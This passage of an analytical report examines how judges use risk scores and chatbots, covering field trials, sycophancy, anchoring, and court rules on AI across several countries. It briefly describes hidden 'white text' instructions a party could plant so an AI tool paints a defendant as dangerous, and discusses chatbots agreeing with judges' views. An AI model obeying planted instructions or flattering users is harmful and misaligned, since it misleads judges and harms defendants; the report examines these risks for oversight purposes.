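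Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the instrument's advice to divert people from prison. Sentences would have been shorter and fewer people would have gone to prison, but reoffending would have risen slightly. The real increase could have been larger, because they assumed that people in prison were no riskier than released people with the same score.

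### Whether overrides make decisions better

Judges see information that a risk instrument leaves out, such as a defendant's behaviour in court or a letter from an employer. They could therefore improve on the score by overriding it, if they can tell useful information from distractions.

Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang tested whether 62 bail judges improved on an algorithm by overriding it. They compared each judge's results with those of an algorithm that released the same share of defendants, because a strict judge will nearly always have fewer missed court dates and rearrests than a lenient one, simply by jailing more people. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants and 16 of them miss court or are rearrested. If releasing the 80 defendants with the lowest risk scores would have led to only 12 such failures, the judge's overrides caused four extra failures without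 freeing anyone extra. The judge had jailed some of the 80 lowest-scoring defendants, so their outcomes are unknown. The researchers could estimate those outcomes because courts assigned cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges released people whom others would have jailed.

Only some judges did better than the algorithm. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, these judges were less likely to release defendants who were charged with violence against an adult or whose cases had aggravating circumstances. The judges who did worse were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which didn't predict misconduct particularly well. The sample is small, but it suggests that two judges can override the algorithm equally often for different reasons, and that an override rate alone doesn't show whether a judge's overrides help.

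The New York study by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues found a similar weakness in judges' decisions. Judges were most likely to release high-risk defendants whose current charge was minor, and they treated low-risk defendants as dangerous when the charge was serious. The current charge is the most prominent fact at a bail hearing, so a judge who overrides a score because of the charge may be giving it too much weight.

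### The randomised trial in Dane County

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai et al., 2020) reports a field experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, that it describes as the first of its kind. In randomly selected cases, the judge at the first hearing received the defendant's Public Safety Assessment scores and a recommendation based on them. In the other cases, the judge received neither. The judge mainly chose between a signature bond, which releases the defendant on a promise to return, and cash bail.

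*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), by Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues, found that the recommendations did not make the judges' decisions more accurate. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi add that, across 1,891 cases, neither kind of error for new offences differed significantly between the two groups, and that this held across race and gender. The trial could have missed a small effect, because if a rate is around 30% and each group contains about half the cases, chance alone can easily produce a gap of four percentage points. The court also randomised cases rather than judges, so judges may have applied what they learned from the scores in some cases to the others, which would shrink any difference.

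Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges who saw the assessment followed its recommendation 70% of the time, but the judges would probably have made many of those decisions without it. In cases where the judge did not see the assessment, the decision and the recommendation were both for a signature bond 54.1% of the time, according to Ben-Michael and colleagues. Including cases in which both favoured cash bail would raise the rate of agreement further.

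Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated that, if the assessment had replaced the judge, its recommendations would have been less accurate than the judge's decisions and would have imposed cash bail on more people who did not need it. A large language model deciding alone would also have been less accurate. Judges in this county were therefore right not to follow the advice every time.

The Dane County study and the study of 62 judges, which mostly favored the algorithm, compare different things, so their results do not necessarily conflict. In the study of 62 judges, Angelova and colleagues asked whether the algorithm made better choices about whom to release when it released as many people as the judge did. In Dane County, the recommendations could subject more or fewer people to cash bail than the judge did. If a county's table of recommendations is too strict, the recommendations can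 do badly even when the scores rank people well.

### How wealth changed the response to a score

In *Impact of Risk Assessment on Judges’ Fairness in Sentencing Relatively Poor Defendants*, Skeem, Scurich and Monahan (2019) tested selective reliance directly by asking 340 American judges to sentence a defendant in a fictional case. The defendant was either relatively poor or relatively affluent, and the judge either did or did not receive a risk assessment, so any difference in how judges responded to the assessment could be traced to the defendant's wealth.

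When given the risk assessment, judges became less likely to imprison the affluent defendant and more likely to imprison the poor one. Palo Alto University's *The role of risk assessment instruments and algorithms in criminal justice* gives a slightly narrower summary of the published article, in which risk information made sentences harsher for poor defendants but not for affluent ones. In both accounts, the same kind of information widened the sentencing gap between rich and poor defendants.

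One possible explanation is that judges thinking about blame may see poverty as a hardship that deserves some sympathy, while judges whose attention has just been drawn to risk may see it as a reason to expect more crime. The experiment doesn't settle whether this explanation is right, and judges may behave differently when a real person is in front of them. But an audit of the instrument alone could not have found the problem.

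According to TechYes' *Pretrial risk assessment algorithms research* (2024), the researcher Esthappan studied judges at work and found that they report using pretrial scores selectively, rather than adopting or rejecting them wholesale. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), which examines judges' resistance to an instrument that predicts reoffending, criticises other studies for assuming without evidence that judges follow such tools uncritically.

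### Why a human decision is not enough

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that judges show no sign so far of over-relying on risk scores, and that this should ease fears of automation bias. They are right that judges rarely seem to follow the advice wholesale. But most of the field studies measured how often judges departed from the advice, or how average outcomes changed. A judge who overrides 30% of recommendations may still be accepting bad ones among the other 70%. To rule that out, researchers would have to examine the cases where the advice was wrong, as in the invented table above.

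The studies also show dangers besides judges following a tool's advice too readily. In Kentucky, judges withheld lenient treatment from Black defendants more often than from white defendants with the same risk. In the experiment with fictional cases, risk information hurt only poor defendants. Angelova and colleagues found that some judges made worse decisions than the algorithm would have. Virginia's 2025 statute requires a human to make the decision, but humans made the decisions in all three studies. Whether human control protects defendants depends on which recommendations judges reject and why, so a court must record both to find out.

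The wider evidence is too weak to establish how much risk scores help overall. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a pooled analysis of 22 observational studies, which found small reductions in both incarceration and reoffending after courts adopted risk instruments. More than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias. Experiments with lay people also suggest a modest influence. In one, participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. In another, people who saw the advice predicted better than people who didn't, but much worse than the algorithm alone. Lay volunteers lack a judge's experience and a judge's concern about press coverage, so these results are weak evidence of how often a judge would change a decision.

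### What changes when the advice is text

Judges' habit of departing from risk scores may not carry over to chatbots. A risk score is a bare number from an official programme, and a judge who disagrees with it has to override it. Courts can count these overrides, though few do it well. A judge who dislikes a chatbot's answer can rephrase the question until it gives an answer the judge agrees with. If the record contains only that final answer, it will show no disagreement. Selective reliance may therefore be easier with a chatbot and harder to detect.

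A chatbot also gives reasons for its advice, but these may not help a judge find mistakes. *Is That Clear?* (2026), a study of how people work with language models, summarises earlier experiments outside the courts in which explanations made people more likely to accept advice whether it was right or wrong. A fluent argument can make a wrong answer more convincing without giving the reader a way to check it, and it may not describe how the model arrived at the answer.

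Sources seem to help users more than explanations do. *Is That Clear?* cites a study in which explanations increased people's reliance on a language model, while sources helped them reject its incorrect answers. People also relied on the answers less when the model expressed uncertainty in the first person. A judge might therefore do better with an unexplained answer and a link to the statute than with a long, persuasive explanation. This is an inference, since the participants were not judges deciding cases.

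Judges must also know when to check a machine's advice. In *From Process to Evidence*, Williams (2026) examines New York's court rules on AI and points out that it is hard to know how carefully to review the tools' output without evidence of how often they fail, how serious the failures are, and how easily they can be detected. A judge can learn from experience that a colleague exaggerates, but may have few chances to learn what a chatbot's mistakes look like if it is usually right.

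### The trial with judges in Pakistan

The largest experiment with judges and a language model took place in Pakistan's trial courts. For *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) built an assistant called JudgeGPT and randomly divided 1,559 judges into three groups. One group of 1,197 judges received the assistant and six evening classes on how to use it. Another 180 received the assistant and a general course on technology and law. The remaining 182 took only the general course.

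JudgeGPT runs on OpenAI's GPT-4 family of models, but it differs from the product that Munir used in Phalia. JudgeGPT searches about 129,000 Pakistani judgments and statutes, gives the model the ten most relevant passages and cites them in footnotes that the judge can open. The classes warned judges about invented citations and taught them to check answers against the sources.

Special classes greatly increased judges' use of the assistant. Judges who took them typed about 212 more prompts each than the group without access, while those who had the assistant but took only the general course typed about 25 more. Nearly 60% of all prompts were requests to explain law or procedure. In about a fifth, the judge had apparently already decided the outcome and wanted help with the text.

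In another fifth of the prompts, judges delegated more substantial work, asking the assistant to assess the right decision, supply the reasoning, or write an opinion or order without much input from them. This is the best available evidence that some judges will ask a language model for the core of a decision when they can do so privately, even after an official course on responsible use. It doesn't show what they did with the answers. A judge may have asked out of curiosity and ignored the answer, or copied it into the order.

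Mehmood and colleagues also found that courts with more trained judges resolved more cases. At the median court, where the early classes had trained about 20% of the judges, the estimated gain was 1,848 cases a year, or 6.3%. This is surprisingly large, because if a fifth of the judges produced the whole gain, each must have resolved nearly a third more cases, even though trained judges consulted the assistant only about five times a week. The estimate compares districts rather than individual judges, and judges had volunteered for the programme, so other differences between districts may account for part of the gain.

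Faster decisions are an improvement only if they are no worse. Appeals per case did not rise and may have fallen slightly, but a mistake leads to an appeal only if someone notices it and can afford to challenge it. The researchers could not yet measure how often higher courts reversed the decisions. They also used a GPT model to compare each judge's opinions from before and after the training. The model rated the later opinion better about 59% of the time for the trained judges and 42% for the judges without access. Two Pakistani lawyers who checked a sample agreed with the model's ratings about 71% of the time, nearly as often as they agreed with each other. However, these ratings assess only the written opinion, and a well-organised opinion can be based on a bad answer.

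The trial therefore doesn't measure over-reliance. That would require knowing which of the assistant's answers were wrong and whether judges accepted them. A follow-up could include a few known errors in practice cases and count how many the trained and untrained judges catch.

### Law students checking an assistant's work

Researchers have come closer to such a test with law students. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) examines debt cases in Los Angeles in which the defendant never responded. Before ruling for the debt collector, the court must check that the papers meet a list of legal requirements. The team built an AI assistant that searches the case file, extracts relevant quotations and confirms that each one appears in the file. It then recommends a finding on whether the case meets each requirement.

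Sixty-six law students trained for 80 minutes and then reviewed 12 cases each, with or without the assistant. Those who had it were 25.9% faster on the average requirement and 5.3 percentage points more accurate. The table shows accuracy on five of the seven requirements.

| Requirement | Students alone | Students with the assistant | Assistant alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date and legal time limit | 78% | 88% | 87% |
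| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 95% | 94% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 92% | 89% |
| Chain of owners of the debt | 88% | 93% | 92% |
| Amount requested matches the complaint | 90% | 91% | 93% |

On most requirements, students using the assistant did slightly better than either students or the assistant alone, so they were not simply copying it. They caught most of its mistakes, but on several requirements they accepted some wrong recommendations in cases that students without the assistant got right. Worledge and colleagues conclude that over-reliance affected few cases but was difficult to eliminate.

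The result is encouraging for tasks like this one, where a student can check a date against a highlighted quotation in seconds. It is weaker evidence about bail, because no quotation in the file can confirm that a defendant has a 30% risk of missing court, and a reviewer can't check a summary of the defendant's character against a single line. The students also had up to ten minutes per case, whereas the court's own lawyers spend about four. With less time, reviewers might benefit more from the assistant or check it less.

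Quotations also cannot alert a student to something the assistant overlooked. The study had too few defective cases to measure this well. For the debtor's address, students with the assistant caught 12 of 19 defects and students without it caught 13.

Earlier experiments with law students had more modest results. Worledge and colleagues recount that 59 students who used GPT-4 for legal drafting worked much faster, with little or no change in quality. In another trial, 206 students read legal complaints with AI help. Highlighting the important passages cut their time by 30% without a measured loss of quality, but AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. This is relevant to judges who use chatbots to summarise files, because a summary replaces the original words that highlighting leaves in place.

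### Drafts as anchors

An anchor is a starting point that pulls a later judgment towards it, even when it is irrelevant. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) describes a well-known 2006 experiment by Englich and colleagues in which experienced legal professionals threw two dice before choosing a sentence for an invented case. Their sentences moved towards the number on the dice, although they could see that it was random. Thomson Reuters' *Invisible judgments* cites a study of 167 federal magistrate judges in which anchoring and other biases also affected decisions.

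A draft order could be a much stronger anchor than a pair of dice, since it looks relevant and comes with reasons. Suppose a clerk asks a chatbot to draft a bail order, and the draft sets bail at $10,000. A judge who considers that excessive may cut it to $7,000 and feel independent of the draft, but would have chosen $2,000 without it. A draft can also influence which issues the judge focuses on, because the judge is likely to spend more time on whatever it discusses at length.

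No published experiment appears to have given judges AI-written drafts and measured this effect. Researchers could do so fairly simply by giving judges the same bail file with a draft granting release, a draft ordering detention, or no draft, and comparing their decisions. Adding drafts by human clerks would show whether it matters that a chatbot wrote the draft.

Some judges try to avoid AI's influence by deciding first. Judge Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas, told Minnesota Lawyer (2026) that in areas he knows well, he sometimes uses AI to draft a ruling after he has reached his judgment. Deciding first should protect the outcome from the draft's influence better than starting with a draft. It protects the reasoning less, because a judge who doesn't write out the reasons may miss a weakness that writing would have exposed.

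### When the chatbot agrees with the judge

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear. Munir's conversation contained a mild example. In *When the Tool Shapes the Thinking*, Judge Schlegel warns that if a question implies a conclusion, the tool tends to build an argument for it. He thinks this can help a lawyer, whose job is to argue one side, but can strengthen a judge's existing bias without the judge noticing. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) similarly warns that when people without lawyers have mistaken ideas about the law, a model may accept those ideas and build on them. Neither work measures how often this happens to judges.

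Agreement from such a chatbot is weak evidence that the judge is right. Agreement from an independent adviser is stronger evidence. Suppose a judge's first view is correct on 800 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and the adviser is also right 80% of the time, whichever view the judge holds. The adviser agrees with 640 of the judge's correct views and 40 of the wrong ones. When they agree, the judge is right in 640 of 680 cases, or 94%, up from 80%.

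Now suppose the judge consults a chatbot that agrees with 95% of correct views and 85% of wrong ones. It agrees in 930 of 1,000 cases, and the judge is right in 760 of those, or 82%, compared with 80% of all cases. The chatbot's agreement should hardly change the judge's confidence, because it would probably have agreed even if the judge were wrong. A judge who treats it like the independent adviser will be far too confident.

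The usual tests of over-reliance look for people who abandon a correct view after seeing bad advice. They can miss cases in which a chatbot encourages a judge's mistake, because the judge never changes position. The harm is that the judge does not look for an objection they would otherwise have looked for. To detect it, researchers would have to give judges a file that contains a good argument against their first impression, let some of them consult a chatbot, and count how many in each group find the argument.

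A judge can reduce the problem by not hinting at a preferred answer, or by asking for the best case against it, as Munir did when he asked for the benefits of refusing bail. But this takes effort when the judge feels most certain. *Is That Clear?* summarises research that found that tools designed to make people deliberate can reduce over-reliance, but that people rate these tools less favourably. Judges may also rate a chatbot less favourably if it argues with them.

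## Rules that now govern judges' use of chatbots

Judges in many countries now have official rules or advice on using chatbots. Nearly all of it covers research, summaries and drafts, the tasks judges most often give chatbots, with very little on forecasts about defendants.

### Binding rules and recommendations

The US federal judiciary relies on recommendations. On 31 July 2025 it sent its judges and staff interim guidance, which the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts described to Senator Grassley as general suggestions. The office's *Annual Report 2025* calls the guidance temporary guideposts. According to Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025), the courts declined to share the text. A defence lawyer who suspects a judge has ignored the guidance therefore can't quote it.

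No permanent policy had replaced it by September 2026. InternetUA's *Судова система США готує нові правила використання ШІ* (2026), which relays a Reuters report, says that a 24-member task force had made 30 recommendations and expected to present more within a year. Its list of more than 60 questions includes the effect of AI on probation and pretrial services, the offices that report on defendants to federal judges. FedScoop's *Use of Perplexity, ChatGPT behind error-ridden orders, federal judges say* quotes Judge Neals as saying that his written ban on AI applies until the judiciary adopts formal, universal rules.

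New York's state courts adopted a binding policy on AI use in October 2025. It covers all judges and employees and, according to Law360's *NY State Courts Release AI Rules For Judges, Staff*, nearly every court-owned device and all court work. The Law Reporters' *New York State Courts Issue AI Use Policy for Judges and Staff* (2025) reports that at least four other states adopted similar rules in the preceding year.

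California's rule of court 10.430, which took effect in September 2025, requires every court that allows generative AI to adopt a policy on it, but the rule covers judges only in work other than deciding cases. A separate, nonbinding standard sets out what judges "should" do when deciding cases. California Courts' *AI Task Force Workstreams* (2025) described plans for both documents and for a model policy that courts could change or ignore. Like SB 36, whose testing duties fall on agencies, the binding rule does not cover a judge who consults a chatbot about a defendant.

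Indiana's Supreme Court also left the details to trial judges, who build their own policies from model policies it approved (Indiana courts, 2026). It did so because county courts differ in staffing, caseloads and resources. Defendants in neighbouring counties may therefore appear before judges who follow different rules.

In England and Wales, guidance from October 2025 applies to all judges and their staff. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, issued on 9 October 2026, adds expectations for how the courts choose and supervise AI tools. Colombia's judicial council adopted guidelines in December 2024, as the Constitutional Court had ordered in T-323. Brazil's National Council of Justice, which oversees most of the country's courts, issued the binding Resolution 615 in March 2025. In Pakistan, a judicial committee published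 national guidelines in April 2026 (Blavatnik School of Government, *Pakistan*, 2026). UNESCO published voluntary guidelines for courts in 2025.

The table gives a stricter and a lighter example of each main requirement.

| Requirement | Stricter example | Lighter example |
|---|---|---|
| Approved tools | New York: only products on an approved list | Brazil: court-provided access preferred, private products possible |
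| Training | New York: compulsory before first use | Pakistan: planned, but not compulsory |
| Confidentiality | England and Wales: only public information may go into a public chatbot | Brazil: confidential material may go in after anonymisation |
| Verification | England and Wales: the judge must verify every output | US federal courts: verification recommended |
| Delegation | Brazil: no predictions of reoffending as grounds for a decision | US federal courts: caution about delegating core functions |
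| Disclosure | Colombia: the judge must disclose the use and explain its role | England and Wales: no general duty |
| Records | Brazil: automatic log inside the court's system | Pakistan: users must be able to identify AI-written passages |
| Testing | England and Wales: a central group assesses new tools and uses | Colombia: the judge must learn how the tool works and what its limits are |

### Approved tools and training

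New York's court employees must complete a training course before using AI tools and may use only those the court system has vetted, according to Queens Daily Eagle's *New bill aims to hold NY judges accountable for AI-generated court errors* (2026). The Law Reporters describes the permitted tools as private models, so what a user types should stay within a protected system.

Thomsen reports in *Most Federal Judges Have Used AI for Court Work, Study Finds* that 61.1% of the federal judges surveyed by Jaitley and colleagues had not been offered AI training or didn't know whether it was available. Of those who had been offered it, 73.8% attended, so the shortage seems to come more from what courts provide than from judges' unwillingness to learn.

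An approved list works only if staff follow it. The intern who used ChatGPT in Neals's chambers was breaking a ban, and a New York clerk can still open a public chatbot on a personal phone. Providing a good approved tool probably helps more than a ban alone, because staff then have less reason to use an unapproved one.

In England and Wales, judges may use only approved tools for judicial purposes, and these must store data in the UK, protect it to a business standard and have web access disabled (Rose, 2026, *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use*). Disabling web access reduces the risk that a judge's question leaks through a search or that a misleading website affects the answer. It also means the tool can't look up recent appeal decisions unless someone has loaded them into it.

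The position statement is hard to reconcile with the older guidance, which still explains how judges can use public chatbots more safely, for example by turning off the chat history. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary says the two documents complement each other. The statement is mainly for the senior judges and officials who manage the adoption of AI. A trial judge who wants to ask ChatGPT a general question about bail law could read the guidance as permission and the statement as a prohibition. The prohibition is the safer reading because the statement is newer and more specific about tools.

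### Confidential information

The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary tells judges to treat anything they type into a public chatbot as published to the whole world. A judge who enters private information by accident must tell a leadership judge and the Judicial Office. California's rule bars court users from putting confidential or non-public information into public AI systems.

These limits matter in criminal cases because a bail file may include medical records, a victim's address or a probation officer's notes, none of which is public. A clerk in London who pasted such a file into a public chatbot for a summary would break the guidance, even if the summary was accurate. The same request to an approved tool could be acceptable, so confidentiality rules do not prevent a summary from leaving out the defendant's hospital letter.

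Brazil's resolution allows judges to use private products, but not with sealed or confidential material unless it has been anonymised or otherwise protected. Anonymising a criminal file requires more than deleting names, since the date, place and an unusual charge may be enough to identify the defendant.

### Checking the output

Every set of rules discussed here makes the judge responsible for accuracy. The federal interim guidance recommends that users independently verify all AI output and take extreme care with novel legal questions. The English position statement requires review, verification and approval of every output used in judicial work.

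English judges must also read the underlying documents themselves. One reason is what the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary calls "white text", which is hidden instructions in a colour that a computer can read but people can't see. A party could hide a line telling an AI tool to describe the defendant as dangerous, and a judge who read only the tool's summary would not know why it was so negative. Reading the documents guards against this, but it takes up much of the time the summary was supposed to save.

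Judge Rodriguez of Texas thinks AI can save time even after its work is checked. Bloomberg Government reports that he wrote a 130-page ruling in the usual way and later had an AI tool draft the findings of fact from the public documents. He estimated that with the tool, the parties could have had an answer in two months instead of ten. His staff must clear new tools with him, run AI work through Microsoft Word's editing features, and check the content in the legal databases Westlaw or Lexis. The database check can catch false citations, while the Word check mostly improves the prose. His estimate comes from one unusually long, civil-style ruling, so it is weak evidence about bail orders, where reading and checking make up a larger share of the work.

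Parties can face a stricter rule on AI than judges do. A federal appeals court now requires human review of all filings that use AI, according to *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule* (Henderson, 2026). Federal judges are only advised to have a human review their own AI-assisted work, although their mistakes bind other people.

These rules are hard to apply to forecasts, because nobody can verify a forecast on the day of a bail hearing. Taken literally, the English rule would prevent a judge from using a chatbot's forecast at all. Its drafters were probably thinking of facts and law, and they don't discuss forecasts.

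### How much of the decision a judge may delegate

In *Ishfaq Ahmad v. Mushtaq Ahmad* (2025), Pakistan's Supreme Court approved of AI as a way to reduce delay, since the constitution promises a fair and speedy trial and the courts have large backlogs. It also held that AI tools "remain subordinate to judicial reasoning" and can never replace a judge. It reasoned that judging requires independence, legal reasoning and empathy, and that AI can introduce bias and narrow a judge's discretion. The Blavatnik School of Government notes that the court warned specifically about bias in tools for bail and sentencing.

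The empathy argument is less useful than the others for setting limits. It is a reason against making a machine the judge, but it does not help decide whether a judge may use one for a summary, a draft or a risk estimate. The court asked Pakistan's judicial policy committee to set those limits in guidelines.

The resulting guidelines of April 2026 allow AI for research, translation, summaries and sample drafts. They also permit "predictive analytics", but the examples they give are estimating how long cases will take and allocating resources. The list isn't exhaustive, so the guidelines neither approve nor expressly forbid predictions about a defendant. They require the judge to reason independently at certain points in the process. High courts may adapt the guidelines to their own needs.

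The US guidance similarly warns against delegating core judicial functions, including decisions. Scottish Legal News' *England* reports that in England and Wales, AI may not determine outcomes or displace a judge's reasoning, assessment of evidence or use of discretion. This is more helpful than a ban on replacing the judge, because it also covers a judge who chooses the result and then has a chatbot supply the reasons. But it is still difficult to enforce. In the trial with Pakistani judges, about a fifth of the prompts delegated substantial work, and the researchers knew this only because they could read the prompts.

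Brazil's resolution is much more concrete. It prohibits courts from basing decisions on systems that assess people's traits or behaviour to predict crime or reoffending. That would cover a purpose-built risk instrument as well as a chatbot, so Brazil has rejected the kind of advice that many American courts require. The resolution doesn't mention predicting missed court dates, which leaves some room for argument about bail. It also bars judges from using private chatbots for tasks it classes as high-risk, such as deciding how the law applies to particular facts. A judge may ask for help with a draft, but must supervise it and remain its author.

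### Telling the parties and keeping records

Colombian judges have the strongest duty to disclose, because T-323 requires them to say that they used AI and explain what it contributed. California's binding rule requires disclosure only when a work the court gives to the public consists entirely of AI output, so changing a few sentences may be enough to avoid disclosure. Under the state's separate standard, judges should consider disclosure when they use AI to create public content.

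The US guidance suggests that judges consider whether to disclose their use of a chatbot, to whom, and whether disclosure would conflict with confidentiality or other duties. In England and Wales, judges generally need not describe their preparation. There is a reasonable case for this, since judges don't list every book or conversation that helped them, and a full list could start disputes about matters that had no effect on the ruling. But in most known cases of undisclosed use, people found out only because the chatbot had left a visible mistake. If judges decide whether to disclose, the parties will therefore have the least information when the chatbot's influence is hardest to see.

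Under Brazil's resolution, a judge who uses generative AI to help write a ruling may choose whether to disclose this in the ruling, but the court's internal system must automatically record the use for statistics, monitoring and possible audits. This record does little to help a defendant challenge a particular order, but it could provide the number of AI-assisted orders, which is needed to calculate an error rate.

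Pakistan's guidelines require users to be able to identify which parts of a document AI generated and explain how they checked those parts. A judge could meet this requirement by answering only when asked, and a defendant who has no reason to suspect AI use may not ask.

### Testing before use

England and Wales have the most developed procedure for testing. A steering group chaired by Sir Colin Birss, the lead judge for AI, assesses legal, ethical, security and data protection questions before any new product or use goes ahead. Rose reports that pilots have covered summaries, transcripts, chronologies and document analysis, and have examined how reliable the tools were and how much human checking they needed. The position statement draws on those pilots, but the published accounts give no error rates, so a judge who learns that a tool has passed still doesn't know how often it leaves important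 facts out of its summaries.

In June 2026, according to Scottish Legal News, the government announced a trial of AI assistants for judges in the Crown Court, which hears serious criminal cases in England and Wales. The assistants would analyse case material, identify cases ready for trial and conduct legal research. The judicial guidance doesn't recommend using AI for legal research, mainly because judges can't verify what public chatbots find. An assistant that searches a maintained legal database could solve this problem, but the trial would need to test whether it does.

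New York's list also depends on vetting, and the state's Advisory Committee on Artificial Intelligence and the Courts (2026) has since published a report with an appendix on the ethics of judges' AI use. A security team may approve a product because it keeps data private, without checking whether its legal answers are right. UNESCO encourages courts to assess a system's effects on rights before they adopt it, and Brazil requires impact assessments for high-risk systems. None of these rules appears to set a maximum error rate or require an accuracy test each time the company replaces the model.

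### The EU's high-risk category

The European Union's AI Act instead puts most of the duties on suppliers. It classes an AI system as high-risk if the system is intended to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to particular facts. The supplier of such a system must manage its risks, use suitable data, document how it works, build in logging and human oversight, and make it appropriately accurate. Courts that use the system must supervise it, keep the logs for at least six months, and tell people when it assists with decisions about them.

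Purely administrative tools, such as software that removes names from judgments, fall outside the high-risk category. The Act also exempts systems that perform only a narrow procedural task, improve finished human work or prepare for an assessment, provided they pose no significant risk. A tool that corrects the grammar of a judge's own reasons might qualify, but one that writes the reasons would not. The exemption never covers systems that profile people, so a bail risk instrument sold to European courts would very likely be high-risk.

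The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to move the start date for this category to 2 December 2027.

Whether ChatGPT falls into the high-risk category depends largely on its "intended purpose", which the Act defines as the use the supplier describes in its instructions, marketing and technical documents. A company that offers a chatbot for general use and doesn't promote it to courts has not supplied a system intended for judges. The same model could become part of a high-risk system if another company used it to build a legal assistant for judges and sold that assistant to a ministry of justice.

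Under Article 25, a user can also take on the supplier's duties by changing the intended purpose of a general-purpose system so that it becomes high-risk. A court administration that set up a chatbot as its official research assistant could well meet this test. It is much less clear whether one judge who types one question would. The judge is using the product for the task that the high-risk category describes, which favours applying the rule. But a single question doesn't alter the product, and no judge could produce technical documentation for a model that a company built and keeps secret. Applying the rule would in effect forbid the use, and the Act doesn't state that this is intended.

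A tool designed for judges will probably be subject to extensive duties, while a general chatbot that a judge opens in a browser will be subject to few that concern courts. The Act also places obligations on developers of general-purpose models, but it doesn't require them to test whether a model summarises a bail file fairly.

Since February 2025, the EU AI Act has prohibited the use of AI to predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. This ban depends less on how a tool is marketed than other parts of the Act do. It could arguably cover a judge who gives a chatbot a defendant's age, job and family situation and asks about the risk of reoffending. The argument is weaker if the judge also includes verified facts about the alleged offence, and it doesn't apply to predictions of missed court dates.

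### Withdrawal and appeal

The quickest remedy for a faulty order is for the judge to withdraw it, as Neals and Wingate did within days of hearing about the errors. This depends on the judge's cooperation, and it can hide the mistake if the original is removed from the public record. The Senate Judiciary Committee reports that Grassley asked both judges to restore their original orders to the docket so the public could see what had happened.

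Otherwise, the main route is an appeal. A higher court can correct a false precedent or an unsupported finding without establishing whether a chatbot produced it. An appeal is less useful when the order reads well and the complaint is that the judge never did the reasoning, as the reversal in the Esquel robbery case showed. Appeals also take time, which matters most to a defendant waiting in jail for the result.

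### Suing the judge

In August 2026 a federal court in Nevada decided whether a litigant could sue a judge for handing a decision to AI. The plaintiff in *Phillips v. Parlade* alleged that a state judge had relied wholly on AI to rule in his case. Judges normally have absolute immunity from damages claims over their rulings, even if they acted wrongly or maliciously. The exceptions are conduct that is not judicial in nature and a clear absence of jurisdiction. The plaintiff argued that both applied, because a ruling made without human thought is not a judicial act and a judge has no power to delegate the whole decision.

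Judge Gloria Navarro rejected both arguments and dismissed the case. To decide whether conduct is judicial, courts consider whether it is a normal function of a judge, took place in chambers, and arose from dealing with the judge in an official capacity, and whether the dispute centred on a pending case. Issuing a ruling is a normal function of a judge, and the complaint did not suggest that the events happened outside chambers. The plaintiff also cited no authority for the claim about jurisdiction.

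The court assumed, without finding, that the state judge had used AI, and held that immunity would apply anyway. Eugene Volokh, a law professor writing in Reason, points out that a litigant can still raise the objection on appeal or in state disciplinary proceedings.

The decision follows from the purpose of immunity, which is to let judges rule without fear that the losing side will sue them. Immunity depends on the kind of act, and a ruling is the same kind of act whether the judge thought about it for a week or copied it from a chatbot. If using AI removed the protection, any litigant who disliked an order could allege that the judge had used it and demand to see the judge's conversations. But under this rule, a person wrongly jailed on a chatbot's advice would probably get no damages from the judge, even with proof that the judge relied on that advice.

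### Discipline and the New York bill

A judge can be disciplined for a ruling that still stands. In November 2026, New York State Senator Michelle Hinchey introduced a bill that would make "fabricated legal authority" in a court order a form of judicial misconduct. According to the Queens Daily Eagle, the State Commission on Judicial Conduct, which can publicly admonish or remove judges, would investigate how much the judge was to blame and whether the fabrication affected the outcome. It would then decide whether to sanction the judge. The bill doesn't forbid judges to use AI. Hinchey says it would be the first law of its kind in the country and plans to push for it in the 2027 session.

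The bill would give judges a strong reason to look up every case they cite. If its wording covers any fabricated authority in an order, the bill could also apply to a judge who signs a lawyer's draft that cites invented cases, as apparently happened in *Shahid v. Esaam*. The commission's duty to consider blame would matter then, because a judge deceived by a lawyer is less at fault than one who never checked a chatbot's output.

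Hinchey cites the recent errors by other judges as a reason for the bill, but the bill might not cover the best-known ones. It reportedly defines fabricated authority as statutes or case law that don't exist, and Grassley's lists of errors in the New Jersey and Mississippi orders include no invented case. The commission would have to decide whether an invented quotation from a real case counts. An invented fact about a defendant or a baseless risk estimate would be even harder to fit into the definition, although either could do more than a false citation to keep someone in jail.

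## What the risk-instrument duties would demand of a chatbot

A judge who asks a chatbot how likely a defendant is to miss court gets the same kind of answer a risk instrument gives, so it makes sense to hold both to the same duties. A chatbot could meet one of those duties today and most of the others after large changes, but it cannot meet the duty to publish its weights.

### The duties one at a time

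| Duty | Can an ordinary chatbot meet it? | What would have to change |
|---|---|---|
| Defined purpose | With changes | The court chooses one outcome, one group of people and one period |
| Fixed inputs | With changes | A standard prompt with blanks, filled from court records |
| Published weights | No | Tests can only estimate how much each fact matters |
| Local validation | With changes | A frozen version, tested on local cases |
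| Bias audit | With changes | The same, plus reliable data on race and sex |
| Revalidation | With changes | A new test whenever the model or prompt changes |
| Notice to the defendant | Yes | Nothing, if the judge shares the question and answer |
| Record of departures | With changes | Automatic storage of every question and answer |

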